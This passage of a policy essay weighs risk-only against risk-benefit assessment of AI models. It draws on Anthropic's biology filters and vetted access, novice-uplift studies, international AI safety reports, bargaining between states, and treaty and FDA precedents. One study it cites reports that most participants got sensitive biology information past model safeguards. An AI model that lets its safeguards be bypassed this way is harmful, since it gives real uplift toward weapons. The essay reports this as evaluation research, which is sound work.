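That is roughly what happened to biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

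In August Anthropic cut biology interruptions by about 85%. This mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. The filters still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so by Anthropic's account Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September Anthropic enrolled the first scientists in a vetted programme, but Mythos 5.1 was then available only to some US organisations.

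How much the scientists lost depends on how good the weaker model was. On one protein-design test in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the less powerful Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. If that gap is typical, a researcher's choice of model matters less than whether she can use either one without safeguards.

Developers can also lose customers when their filters block too much. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to loosen filters, in addition to the public benefit.

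### Does skill in biology translate into danger?

The case for blocking AI help with biology depends on how much a model would help someone make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory rather than with written exams. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and the researchers randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models without the usual safety filters as well. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus.

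Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

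These models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but their effect was much smaller than those scores might have suggested. The models often gave participants wrong information about materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. About 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The safeguards therefore did little to stop people in this study, however much they may hinder legitimate users elsewhere.

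Later evidence concerns stronger models and more skilled users. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and disclosed no independent assessment of these risks.

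The student trial and Anthropic's warning are compatible, because a model can greatly help people with laboratory experience even if it is of little use to those without it. If so, the people it could make most dangerous have much the same training as those who would use it to develop medicines. A developer can't separate the two groups by asking for a biology degree, and can't always separate them by their questions. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Vetting therefore has to cover who the researchers work for and what they do with the model once they have it.

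### Choosing among three options

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It can release the model to everyone, give it only to vetted users, or withhold it. All the numbers here are invented, on a single scale:

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| Vetted access | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Withholding | 0 | 10 | −10 |

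Withholding still causes some harm, because defenders leave flaws unrepaired that the model would have found.

A developer that wants only to minimize harm withholds the model. One that wants the greatest net benefit chooses vetted access. A third might accept any option with an expected harm of no more than 20, which rules out general release but permits withholding and vetted access. To choose between those two, the developer needs the benefit column.

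A skill threshold gives even less guidance, because the model has the same skill in every row. If crossing the threshold rules out only release to everyone, the developer avoids the worst option. If it rules out any release, the developer is 55 points worse off than with vetted access.

The answer also depends on which options the developer thinks of. Anthropic used a fourth option when it split its model into Fable, a filtered version for everyone, and Mythos, a fuller version for vetted users. Suppose this option has a benefit of 90 and an expected harm of 30. Its net benefit of 60 is the highest of the four, but its expected harm exceeds the limit of 20. The developer then has to decide whether it set the limit to protect people from a harm they shouldn't have to bear, or only as a rough guide to what was worthwhile. If the limit was only a rough guide, the developer should reconsider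 it.

### Repaired flaws and new medicines

Much of what defenders gain from a hacking model is avoided harm. When a hospital repairs a flaw, for example, criminals can't use that flaw to shut the hospital down. An assessor can count this gain without tallying benefits separately, by estimating the expected damage from cyberattacks under each deployment option.

Suppose 45 points of the benefit in both release options come from preventing attacks that the first table didn't count as harm. Under withholding, those attacks happen. A wider account of the risk takes the 45 points out of the benefit of each release option and adds them to the harm from withholding:

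| Option | Remaining benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 55 | 120 |
| Vetted access | 15 | 15 |
| Withholding | 0 | 55 |

Vetted access now causes the least harm and is the only option within the limit of 20. Its net benefit is still 55 points higher than that of withholding, because the assessor has only moved the prevented attacks from one column to the other. The assessor has to be careful not to count them in both.

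A risk report on a hacking model is too narrow, even as an account of cyberattacks, if it covers only the attacks the model would enable and omits those it could help defenders prevent. Critics who say such a report ignores the benefits may therefore be objecting that it covers too few risks.

Even an excellent study of biological weapons would leave out most of the benefits of drug discovery. It would include a vaccine against a likely weapon, but not a new cancer drug, because that doesn't prevent biological attacks. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 targets yielded strong candidates. By September the company had laboratory results for 12 targets, where nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%.

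Counting disease as a harm in the risk account would require the assessors to estimate the value of medical research, which experts on weapons are poorly placed to do. They would also have to discount the company's figures heavily. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that much of the delay in drug development comes from policy and operations rather than science, so designing proteins ten times faster won't produce medicines ten times faster.

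A developer that assesses only risks will therefore find it harder to account for blocked biology research than for the defensive value of a hacking model. Better risk analysis can capture most of that defensive value, but the developer would need to estimate the value of new medicines separately.

### What if attackers gain first?

A sceptic can accept all the numbers in the first table and still object that they don't show how quickly each side can act. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but a defender has to confirm it, tell whoever maintains the software, wait for a repair, and get users to install it. Anthropic itself says that these steps, rather than finding flaws, are now the bottleneck for defenders. A model that helps both sides equally could therefore do serious damage in its first months, even if software ends up safer.

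Suppose, in another invented example, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws and defenders can repair 50 a week. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, all 1,000 flaws are open to attack. If defenders get it 10 weeks earlier, 500 remain when attackers get access, and with a 20-week head start, none remain. Repairing flaws twice as fast would prevent as many attacks as doubling the head start, so a developer that gives defenders early access should also help them with repairs.

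The objection is a strong argument against immediate general release, but it supports staged access. It supports complete withholding only if vetted users would leak or misuse the model on a large scale. In the first table, withholding would become the better choice if the harm from vetted access rose from 15 to more than 70, or if the benefit fell from 60 to below 5, perhaps because repairs came too late. OpenAI tries to limit leaks by checking identities and monitoring use, and since September it has required individual users in its programme to log in with a physical security key.

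A developer's head start is also temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Withholding a model doesn't stop others from building similar ones, and any flaws still unrepaired when they do will become more dangerous. The harm from withholding could therefore be much higher than 10 if rivals are close behind, and a developer can't learn how close they are by testing its own model.

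Not every defender gets the head start, either. After its June expansion, Project Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Repairs reach more people than access does, because everyone who installs a Windows update benefits from Microsoft's fixes. But a small water company that runs its own old software may have to wait until the model is on general sale, when attackers can buy it too.

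Most estimates of how much access helps defenders come from the companies that sell it. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers sales to defenders a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a reason to overstate the defensive benefits.

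## How do risk-only reports affect bargaining between states over AI?

A hacking model from one country can help criminals shut down hospitals in another, so a government can't fully protect its citizens by regulating only its own developers. Governments that want joint limits have to bargain over them, and each has to consider what it would give up. The main scientific report they have commissioned on advanced AI covers only the risks.

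### What the international reports cover

Governments agreed to support that report at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), left out a full assessment of benefits. Bengio and 95 other experts published the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It acknowledges that AI usually helps people and organisations to be more effective, but it doesn't aim to assess all of AI's effects on society, "including its many potential benefits". Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel said in *‘The stakes are high’* that the task was to ask "what can go wrong?"

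The 2026 edition is even narrower. Bengio and colleagues focused on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They also dropped a chapter on the gap between countries that develop AI and countries that don't. By treating exclusion from AI development as a risk, that chapter had brought some of AI's benefits into a risk-only report.

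The scope of the International AI Safety Report was narrowed partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new United Nations Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) instructs the panel's 40 members to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of non-military AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel.

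In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a balanced analysis, without undue optimism or pessimism. The report gives concrete examples of benefits, such as AI helping to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. But the panel couldn't say with confidence whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. It also found that the danger from biological weapons is poorly understood.

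A negotiator who reads both reports gets a long account of the risks and some good examples of benefits, but no estimate of what her country would lose by holding back. Neither report covers what a rival's armed forces could gain, which may be what her government most wants to know.

### What governments said they wanted

The summits' names changed from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Action" in Paris in February 2025 and "AI Impact" in Delhi a year later. Opportunity had been on the agenda from the start. The Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed, mentions AI's "enormous global opportunities" in its first sentence. At Seoul in May 2024, governments named innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety.

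In Paris, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, while China and India signed it. The United States had nominated a Commerce Department official to advise on the 2025 safety report, but it isn't among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 report that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion. He called fair access to computing power and data essential. Many lower-income countries have made similar demands. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, a bloc of developing countries told the Assembly in February 2026 that well-governed AI could expand access to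 education and health care. China asked the new AI panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue".

The Chinese and American governments both see large benefits in AI, and each wants to be the one that supplies it to other countries. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* contrasts China's view of AI as geopolitical infrastructure with the American view of it as a driver of economic growth and central to national security.

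Including benefits in the UN panel's mandate didn't win American support. The United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. It called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". That objection was to the UN's role, so a longer chapter on benefits would not have addressed it.

### A bargain between two states

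A simple model shows when information about benefits could matter. Suppose states A and B are each deciding whether to deploy a dangerous AI system. A would gain 3 units from deploying and B would gain 4.5, but every deployment would also do 2 units of harm to each state. The table gives the result for each state.

| | B deploys | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A deploys | A: −1, B: 0.5 | A: 1, B: −2 |
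| A holds back | A: −2, B: 2.5 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it deploys, because it gains 3 and suffers only 2 of the harm it causes. B is likewise better off by 2.5 by deploying. So both deploy, and A ends up at −1 and B at 0.5.

If both states held back, each would get 0. Compared with both deploying, A would gain 1 but B would lose 0.5, so B would refuse unless A paid it. Any payment between 0.5 and 1 would leave both better off than if both deployed.

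More generally, let h be the harm that each deployment does to each state, and let b be a state's benefit from deploying. When both deploy, each suffers 2h. B therefore needs a payment of more than its own b minus 2h, and A will pay up to 2h minus its own b. A report that estimates only h tells the negotiators that mutual restraint would spare each state 4 units of harm. It doesn't tell them whether B needs a payment, or how large the payment must be:

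- If B's benefit were 3.5, it would accept mutual restraint without being paid, because it would end up at −0.5 if both deployed.
- If B's benefit were 5.5, it would want more than 1.5, which is more than A would pay.

A risk-only report can still make a deal possible. Suppose new evidence convinced both governments that each deployment does 2.5 units of harm instead of 2. B's net payoff would then be −0.5 if both deployed, so it would accept mutual restraint without compensation. For a government that has underestimated the danger, this information might be more useful than any estimate of the benefits.

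In this example, however, A and B do best in total if B deploys and pays A to hold back, because B's deployment benefits B by 4.5 and harms the two states by 4 in total. With a payment of 1.5, A ends up at −0.5 and B at 1, which is better for both than the −0.75 and 0.75 they would get if both held back and A paid B 0.75. A report that covers only harm gives the negotiators no reason to consider letting one state deploy.

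The answer changes again if deployment also harms a third state that can't build such systems. If that state loses 2 from each deployment, B's deployment does 6 units of harm in total, more than its benefit of 4.5, and mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for the three states together. A and B could still make their private deal at the third state's expense, so countries without advanced AI have good reason to want to take part in the negotiations.

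### Can negotiators find out the benefits for themselves?

B knows without a scientific report that it would refuse. It can ask for money, technology or trade concessions, and A can decide whether to accept those terms. The omission distorts A's decision if A reads only about the harm, mistakes B's refusal for recklessness and offers nothing, but would have made an offer had it known what B stood to lose.

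B also has a reason to exaggerate its benefit. If it persuades A that the benefit is 4.9, A will think B needs at least 0.9 and may pay nearly twice as much as necessary. A can gain by exaggerating too, because if it claims a benefit of 3.4, it can insist that it would pay no more than 0.6. An independent estimate of both benefits would make such bluffs harder. But governments that help write the estimate could exaggerate their benefits there too, so independence matters at least as much for estimating the benefits as for estimating the risks.

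In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, describes a dispute over the panel's independence. The developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence it. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

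At the IPCC, the climate panel, scientists assess the evidence but governments approve the summaries, which makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later. But each round of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel has to report every year, and a government could spend more than a year disputing an estimate of what its own industry stands to gain.

### What would stop a state from cheating?

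The model's most serious omission is enforcement. Once both states have promised to hold back, B can gain 2.5 by deploying in secret. If A would detect this only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 5 to deter B. Negotiators therefore need to know the benefits of deployment to set both the penalties and the payment.

Withholding the payment might not be enough to stop B from cheating. Suppose A pays B 0.75 at the end of every year in which B complies. In a year when B cheats, it gets 2.5 instead of 0.75, a gain of 1.75. If the deal then collapses and both deploy, B gets 0.5 a year instead of 0.75. Those losses would take seven years to cancel out the gain, and a government facing an election or a war may not look that far ahead.

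Promises without enforcement are easier to obtain. President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that AI shouldn't launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work. Neither government could learn from a risk report or a study of benefits what is running in the other's military data centres.

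The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although companies compete within it. It assumes that both states agree on the size of the harm, but they may disagree about that as well. A state can also limit a system's use without giving it up completely, so negotiators have more options than the four in the table.

### Does a warning advertise a weapon?

A report on an AI system's dangerous capabilities may make governments want those capabilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it warned software makers but also showed every intelligence agency what such a model could do. Warnings have had a similar effect on terrorists. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make.

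Suppose a state in the model gains 2 extra units of military advantage if it alone deploys, and its rival loses 2. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out, so B needs the same payment as before to agree to mutual restraint. But B's gain from cheating rises from 2.5 to 4.5, and A would lose 4 instead of 2 if B cheated. A report that reveals a military advantage can therefore wreck a deal by making both sides more afraid of being cheated, even though mutual restraint is as good for them as before.

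This argument supports withholding technical details more than it supports keeping the danger secret. Major powers have their own experts and would probably discover the advantage anyway. Adding a chapter on benefits could make the problem worse if it described how a system would help a country's armed forces. The UN panel avoids this by excluding military AI, but that means it doesn't cover a large part of what governments are bargaining over.

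Defenders of risk-only reports can also argue that rival states find it easier to agree on shared harms than on disputed gains. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to build a virus with AI, and scientists can study that danger without estimating how either economy will grow. A report on the gains would have to estimate, for example, how much China loses because the United States won't sell it certain chips. The two governments would dispute the answer, and some American officials would count China's loss as a benefit.

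The agreement that the United States and China reached in September 2026 gives this argument some support. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which is a limited arrangement for dealing with harm. They left benefits to a separate dialogue, which both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". They were willing to discuss both, but their more practical commitment concerned incidents.

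### Two chemical treaties

The Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted in 2001, restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and travel long distances. It starts with the danger and considers benefits later:

1. A committee of experts screens the chemical to see whether it lasts, builds up in living things, travels far and causes harm.
2. The committee writes a risk profile, which asks whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from where people use it to justify global action.
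3. It then evaluates possible controls, including their costs, the alternatives and the effects on society.
4. The member governments decide whether to ban or restrict the chemical, and can allow exemptions.

The insecticide endosulfan went through all four steps. The European Union proposed it in 2007, and the committee finished the risk profile in 2009 and the evaluation of controls in 2010. India, a major producer and user, objected to a ban. In 2011 the governments agreed to phase endosulfan out, with temporary exemptions for particular crops and pests and a programme to develop alternatives. India accepted these terms. Even after the committee had found endosulfan dangerous, the negotiators still had to offer something to a country that would lose more than the others.

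The convention also lets countries use DDT against insects that spread diseases such as malaria. In both cases, assessing the danger separately did no obvious harm to the final decision, because governments could consider the chemical's uses at a later stage.

The Rotterdam Convention requires much less of its members. Exporters of a hazardous chemical listed under it have to share information about the danger and respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept shipments, but listing doesn't ban the chemical. The convention's expert committee reviews the national bans and risk evaluations behind a proposal, but it doesn't separately study the costs and benefits of listing.

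The committee recommended listing chrysotile asbestos in 2005. Governments have considered the listing at every regular conference since 2006 but have never agreed to it. A few countries blocked it again at the most recent conference, in Geneva in spring 2025. Opponents over the years have included Russia and Kazakhstan, which mine chrysotile, and this commercial interest made it harder to agree on the harm. Opponents argue that people can use chrysotile safely, although IARC classifies every form of asbestos as carcinogenic to humans.

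Canada's change of position suggests that the benefits mattered more than the evidence of harm. Canada helped to block the listing for years and was the last country holding out in 2011. In 2012, it announced that it would no longer object. The scientific case had hardly changed in a year, but Canada had much less to lose because its last asbestos mines had stopped work and Quebec's new government had cancelled a loan to reopen one.

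A socio-economic study might not have got chrysotile listed. Every Rotterdam member can veto a listing, while Stockholm members can vote by a three-quarters majority if they can't reach consensus. That difference alone might explain the results. Such a study could have shown what the mining towns would lose and how much it would cost to help them, but somebody would still have had to provide the money.

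### Nuclear technology in exchange for restraint

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 resembles the deal in which B deploys and compensates A. It recognised five states that already had nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to share it as fully as possible. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

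About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the offer of civilian nuclear technology. Many members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, and others relied on American or Soviet protection. Only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations, though many more use nuclear technology in medicine and farming.

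The negotiators also badly overestimated one of the benefits. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, so the treaty promised to share the benefits of peaceful explosions with members that had given up the bomb. No country ever received this help. The treaty survived, which suggests that states can strike a lasting bargain without an accurate estimate of the benefits, though a state that had joined mainly for this one would have made a poor deal.

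Sharing the technology also spread some of the danger. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Providing dual-use technology in return for an agreement can increase the harm that the agreement is meant to reduce.

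### Could states share AI's benefits instead?

Cullen O'Keefe applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2024 proposal called *Chips for Peace*. The United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop states outside the arrangement from undermining it. In 2025, Claire Dennis and colleagues at GovAI set out three broad things that countries could share: the resources for developing AI (such as computing power), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns.

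The leading AI countries have plenty to share. According to the UN panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. The panel suggests cheaper access to models for local developers, credits for computing power, and the Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the panel, warned at the report's release that humanity would fail to realise AI's potential gains on its present path.

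Most of these proposals aim to reduce inequality, which is a good reason to share whether or not anybody offers restraint in return. But sharing in exchange for restraint only works if the recipient is a state whose choices matter. A country that can't train an advanced model gives up little by promising not to, though it may have something else to offer, such as refusing to host data centres for developers trying to escape regulation elsewhere. The United States and China might exchange restraint on AI for concessions on unrelated issues. Their September summit also covered tariffs and coal, though neither government said it had traded these for restraint on AI.

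Access can also be worth less to the recipient than to the giver. The Indian eye screening worked because a network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's later work, reports that many systems perform much worse in underrepresented languages. In the two-state model, suppose A offers access that it values at 0.75, but B values that access at 0.3 because B lacks the staff and data to use it well. B still refuses. The negotiators would need evidence about what the access would do in B's hospitals and schools, which neither a risk report nor a general list of AI's benefits provides.

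How A shares its model with B also affects enforcement. If A gives B access through the internet, it can cut B off for breaking the agreement. It can't take back the model's weights once B has them, and B can then remove the safeguards. Internet access is therefore the better incentive for A to offer. But B may not want to depend on a rival that can switch off its hospitals' software during a trade dispute. China appealed to this worry at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where its representative defended every country's right to choose AI products without having to take sides (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026).

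## What happened where risks and benefits were assessed side by side?

Somebody has to estimate a technology's benefits before a government gives it up or a company releases it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for every new medicine it approves. US officials also tried to do it for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but those benefits were much harder to estimate.

### How FDA explains a decision about a medicine

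Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to prove that their products work, so FDA was weighing benefits against harms long before it introduced a standard form for doing so, the Benefit-Risk Framework, during the 2010s. Prometrika, a research company that works for drug makers, reproduces the form as a table with four rows: the condition, the current treatments, the benefits, and the risks and how to manage them. For each row, reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion, and FDA posts its review online after approving the drug.

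The two columns separate the evidence from FDA's judgment, which makes disagreements easier to locate. A doctor might accept FDA's figures for a side effect but give it more weight than FDA did.

In 2017, FDA declined to approve romosozumab, an osteoporosis drug that Amgen and UCB sell as Evenity, and asked for data from a newer trial, which had found a possible heart risk. FDA approved the drug in April 2019. The table summarises the main evidence under the framework's headings.

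| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusion behind the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Osteoporosis weakens bones. Fractures can disable older women, and hip fractures can kill them | Serious enough to justify some risk |
| Current treatments | Alendronate and other drugs prevent many fractures, but some women still break bones | Women at high risk need more options |
| Benefits | In a trial of 4,093 women, 6.2% had a new spinal fracture within two years if they took romosozumab for a year and then alendronate, against 11.9% on alendronate alone | Better than a standard treatment |
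| Risks and their management | In the first year of that trial, 2.0% on romosozumab had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal heart or circulatory problem, against 1.1% on alendronate. A larger trial against a placebo found no difference | Approve for women at high risk of fracture, with a prominent warning and advice not to give it within a year of a heart attack or stroke |

For every 1,000 women in the first trial, romosozumab prevented about 57 from having a new spinal fracture, while about nine more had one of the heart or circulatory events. Subtracting nine from 57 would not give the net benefit, because many spinal fractures show up only on X-rays, while a stroke can kill. The FDA weighed the benefit against the harm by judgment, without a formula.

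An official might well have refused the drug after seeing only the heart data, or might have approved it for every woman with osteoporosis after seeing only the fracture data. Because FDA had both, it could look for the women who stood to gain most. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes that FDA's 2023 guidance explicitly allows approval when a drug's benefits outweigh its risks in only part of the population.

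The figures could be quite different for women with stronger bones. Suppose romosozumab prevents only a tenth as many spinal fractures in them but carries the same danger to the heart. Among 1,000 such women, it would prevent spinal fractures in about six and cause about nine serious events.

### Did the framework change any decisions?

FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making* lists greater clarity, transparency and consistency as the aims of this work. FDA wanted to explain its decisions better, which doesn't necessarily mean changing them.

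There seems to be no good study of whether the framework changed which drugs FDA approved. Such a study would be difficult because FDA eventually used the framework for all new drugs and had always considered benefits. Researchers could give the same application to two groups of reviewers, have only one group fill in the form, and compare their decisions. Until someone does that, the framework is better evidence that an agency can explain its judgments clearly than that assessing risks and benefits side by side improves those judgments.

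FDA's rules of evidence probably protect its decisions more than the form does. The company has to show the benefit in controlled trials, and FDA's own statisticians examine the data. Amgen couldn't count discounts for charities or its advice to legislators as benefits of romosozumab, though Anthropic counted both kinds of benefit in its first risk-benefit determination. Fees from drug companies pay for much of FDA's reviewing, so it isn't completely independent of the industry, but its reviewers don't profit from selling the drug.

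A general-purpose AI model is harder to assess in this way than romosozumab. The drug has one main use, and researchers can count fractures in a trial. People use the model for thousands of things, and its developer may replace it before a two-year trial ends.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters hoped the work would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in the wild, while opponents feared that an altered virus would escape. Research that gives a virus new abilities is called gain-of-function research.

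In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to NSABB (2016), the government's biosecurity advisory board. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, then hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. NIH also commissioned a separate ethical analysis, according to NSABB's draft recommendations.

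Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented Gryphon's eight-month study to the board. His team had used a different method for each part:

- For accidents, it made numerical estimates of how a mistake in a laboratory could lead to an infection and then an outbreak.
- For theft and terrorism, it used numbers only in part. Nobody has good figures for how often an attacker would target a virus laboratory.
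- For benefits, it described what the experiments could contribute to vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance, and whether safer methods could do the same.

Benefits were harder to quantify because they depend on a long series of later events. An experiment might reveal a mutation that makes a virus spread. The discovery saves lives only if somebody finds the mutation in a wild virus, recognises the danger, and persuades governments to act in time. If each step has a 10% to 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is between 0.1% and 12.5%. The analyst would still have to estimate how many lives the warning saved.

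Gryphon's risk estimates measured how much more dangerous a modified virus was than a natural one. As with marginal risk in AI, these estimates depend on the baseline. At a National Academies meeting in 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic flu virus as the baseline. That virus killed tens of millions of people, so even an extremely dangerous modified strain could look no worse than it.

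### What critics said about the numbers

The risks were at least as disputed as the benefits. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Allowing for how deadly the pandemic might be, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his own laboratory, such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate of the probability is more than three million times as high.

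Researchers such as Fouchier and Kawaoka thought their opponents undervalued what the experiments could do for surveillance and vaccines. Lipsitch objected that the experiments should be compared with safer research that the same money could pay for. If safer work would bring 80% of the benefit, only the other 20% counts in favour of the dangerous experiment. Listing everything it might achieve would therefore exaggerate the case for it, even if every item were true.

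The study's length also made it hard to check. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015), Klotz, a fellow at an arms-control organisation, complained of having less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and decided to examine only the chapter on accidents. Even when a study covers both risks and benefits, the benefits can receive less scrutiny if critics have time for only one chapter.

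### How the policy changed

In May 2016 the advisory board recommended extra review for a small share of gain-of-function experiments, including a judgment on whether their benefits justified the risks. Officials adopted that approach in 2017 but have since changed the policy more than once.

| Date | Policy | How benefits counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause for certain experiments | Only through exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security |
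| December 2017 | NIH lifted the pause, and a health department panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals | The benefits had to justify the risks, and no equally effective safer method could exist |
| May 2024 | The White House announced wider rules, to start a year later | Research institutions had to assess risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks |
| May 2025 | President Trump suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement for the 2024 rules within 120 days | The suspension applied because of what an experiment could do, whatever its benefits |

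The White House missed the 120-day deadline. Suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory probably influenced the 2025 order more than any new comparison of risks and benefits did.

The 2017 procedure required reviewers to compare risks and benefits, but outsiders couldn't see how they did it. The panel cleared bird flu projects in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories in 2018, and the public learned of this from the journal *Science* the next year. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the government hadn't published its reasoning. People who disagreed with the panel had nothing comparable to FDA's review of romosozumab, which anyone can read and check for weak points.

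### Four ways to report on an AI model

A government or developer could borrow from these procedures in several ways. The table compares four possible designs.

| Design | Independence | Completeness | Speed | Room for inflated benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A risk report with a fixed limit | High if outsiders write the report and set the limit | Leaves out benefits, except any that influenced the limit | Fast | Little, once the limit is in place |
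| One combined report by the developer | Low | Can cover both sides | Fast | A lot |
| Two reports by separate authors, joined by a named decision-maker | High if neither author profits from release | Covers both sides | Slow | Some, because the developer supplies much of the data |
| A risk estimate for each release option | Depends on the author | Includes attacks that a model helps prevent, but not most other benefits | Moderate | Some, through optimistic claims about prevention |

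A fixed limit suits a danger so large that no plausible benefit could justify it. For smaller dangers it can be a poor guide, because the same limit applies to a model that speeds up cancer research and one that writes advertisements. It can also lead to arguments about whether a model has exceeded the limit.

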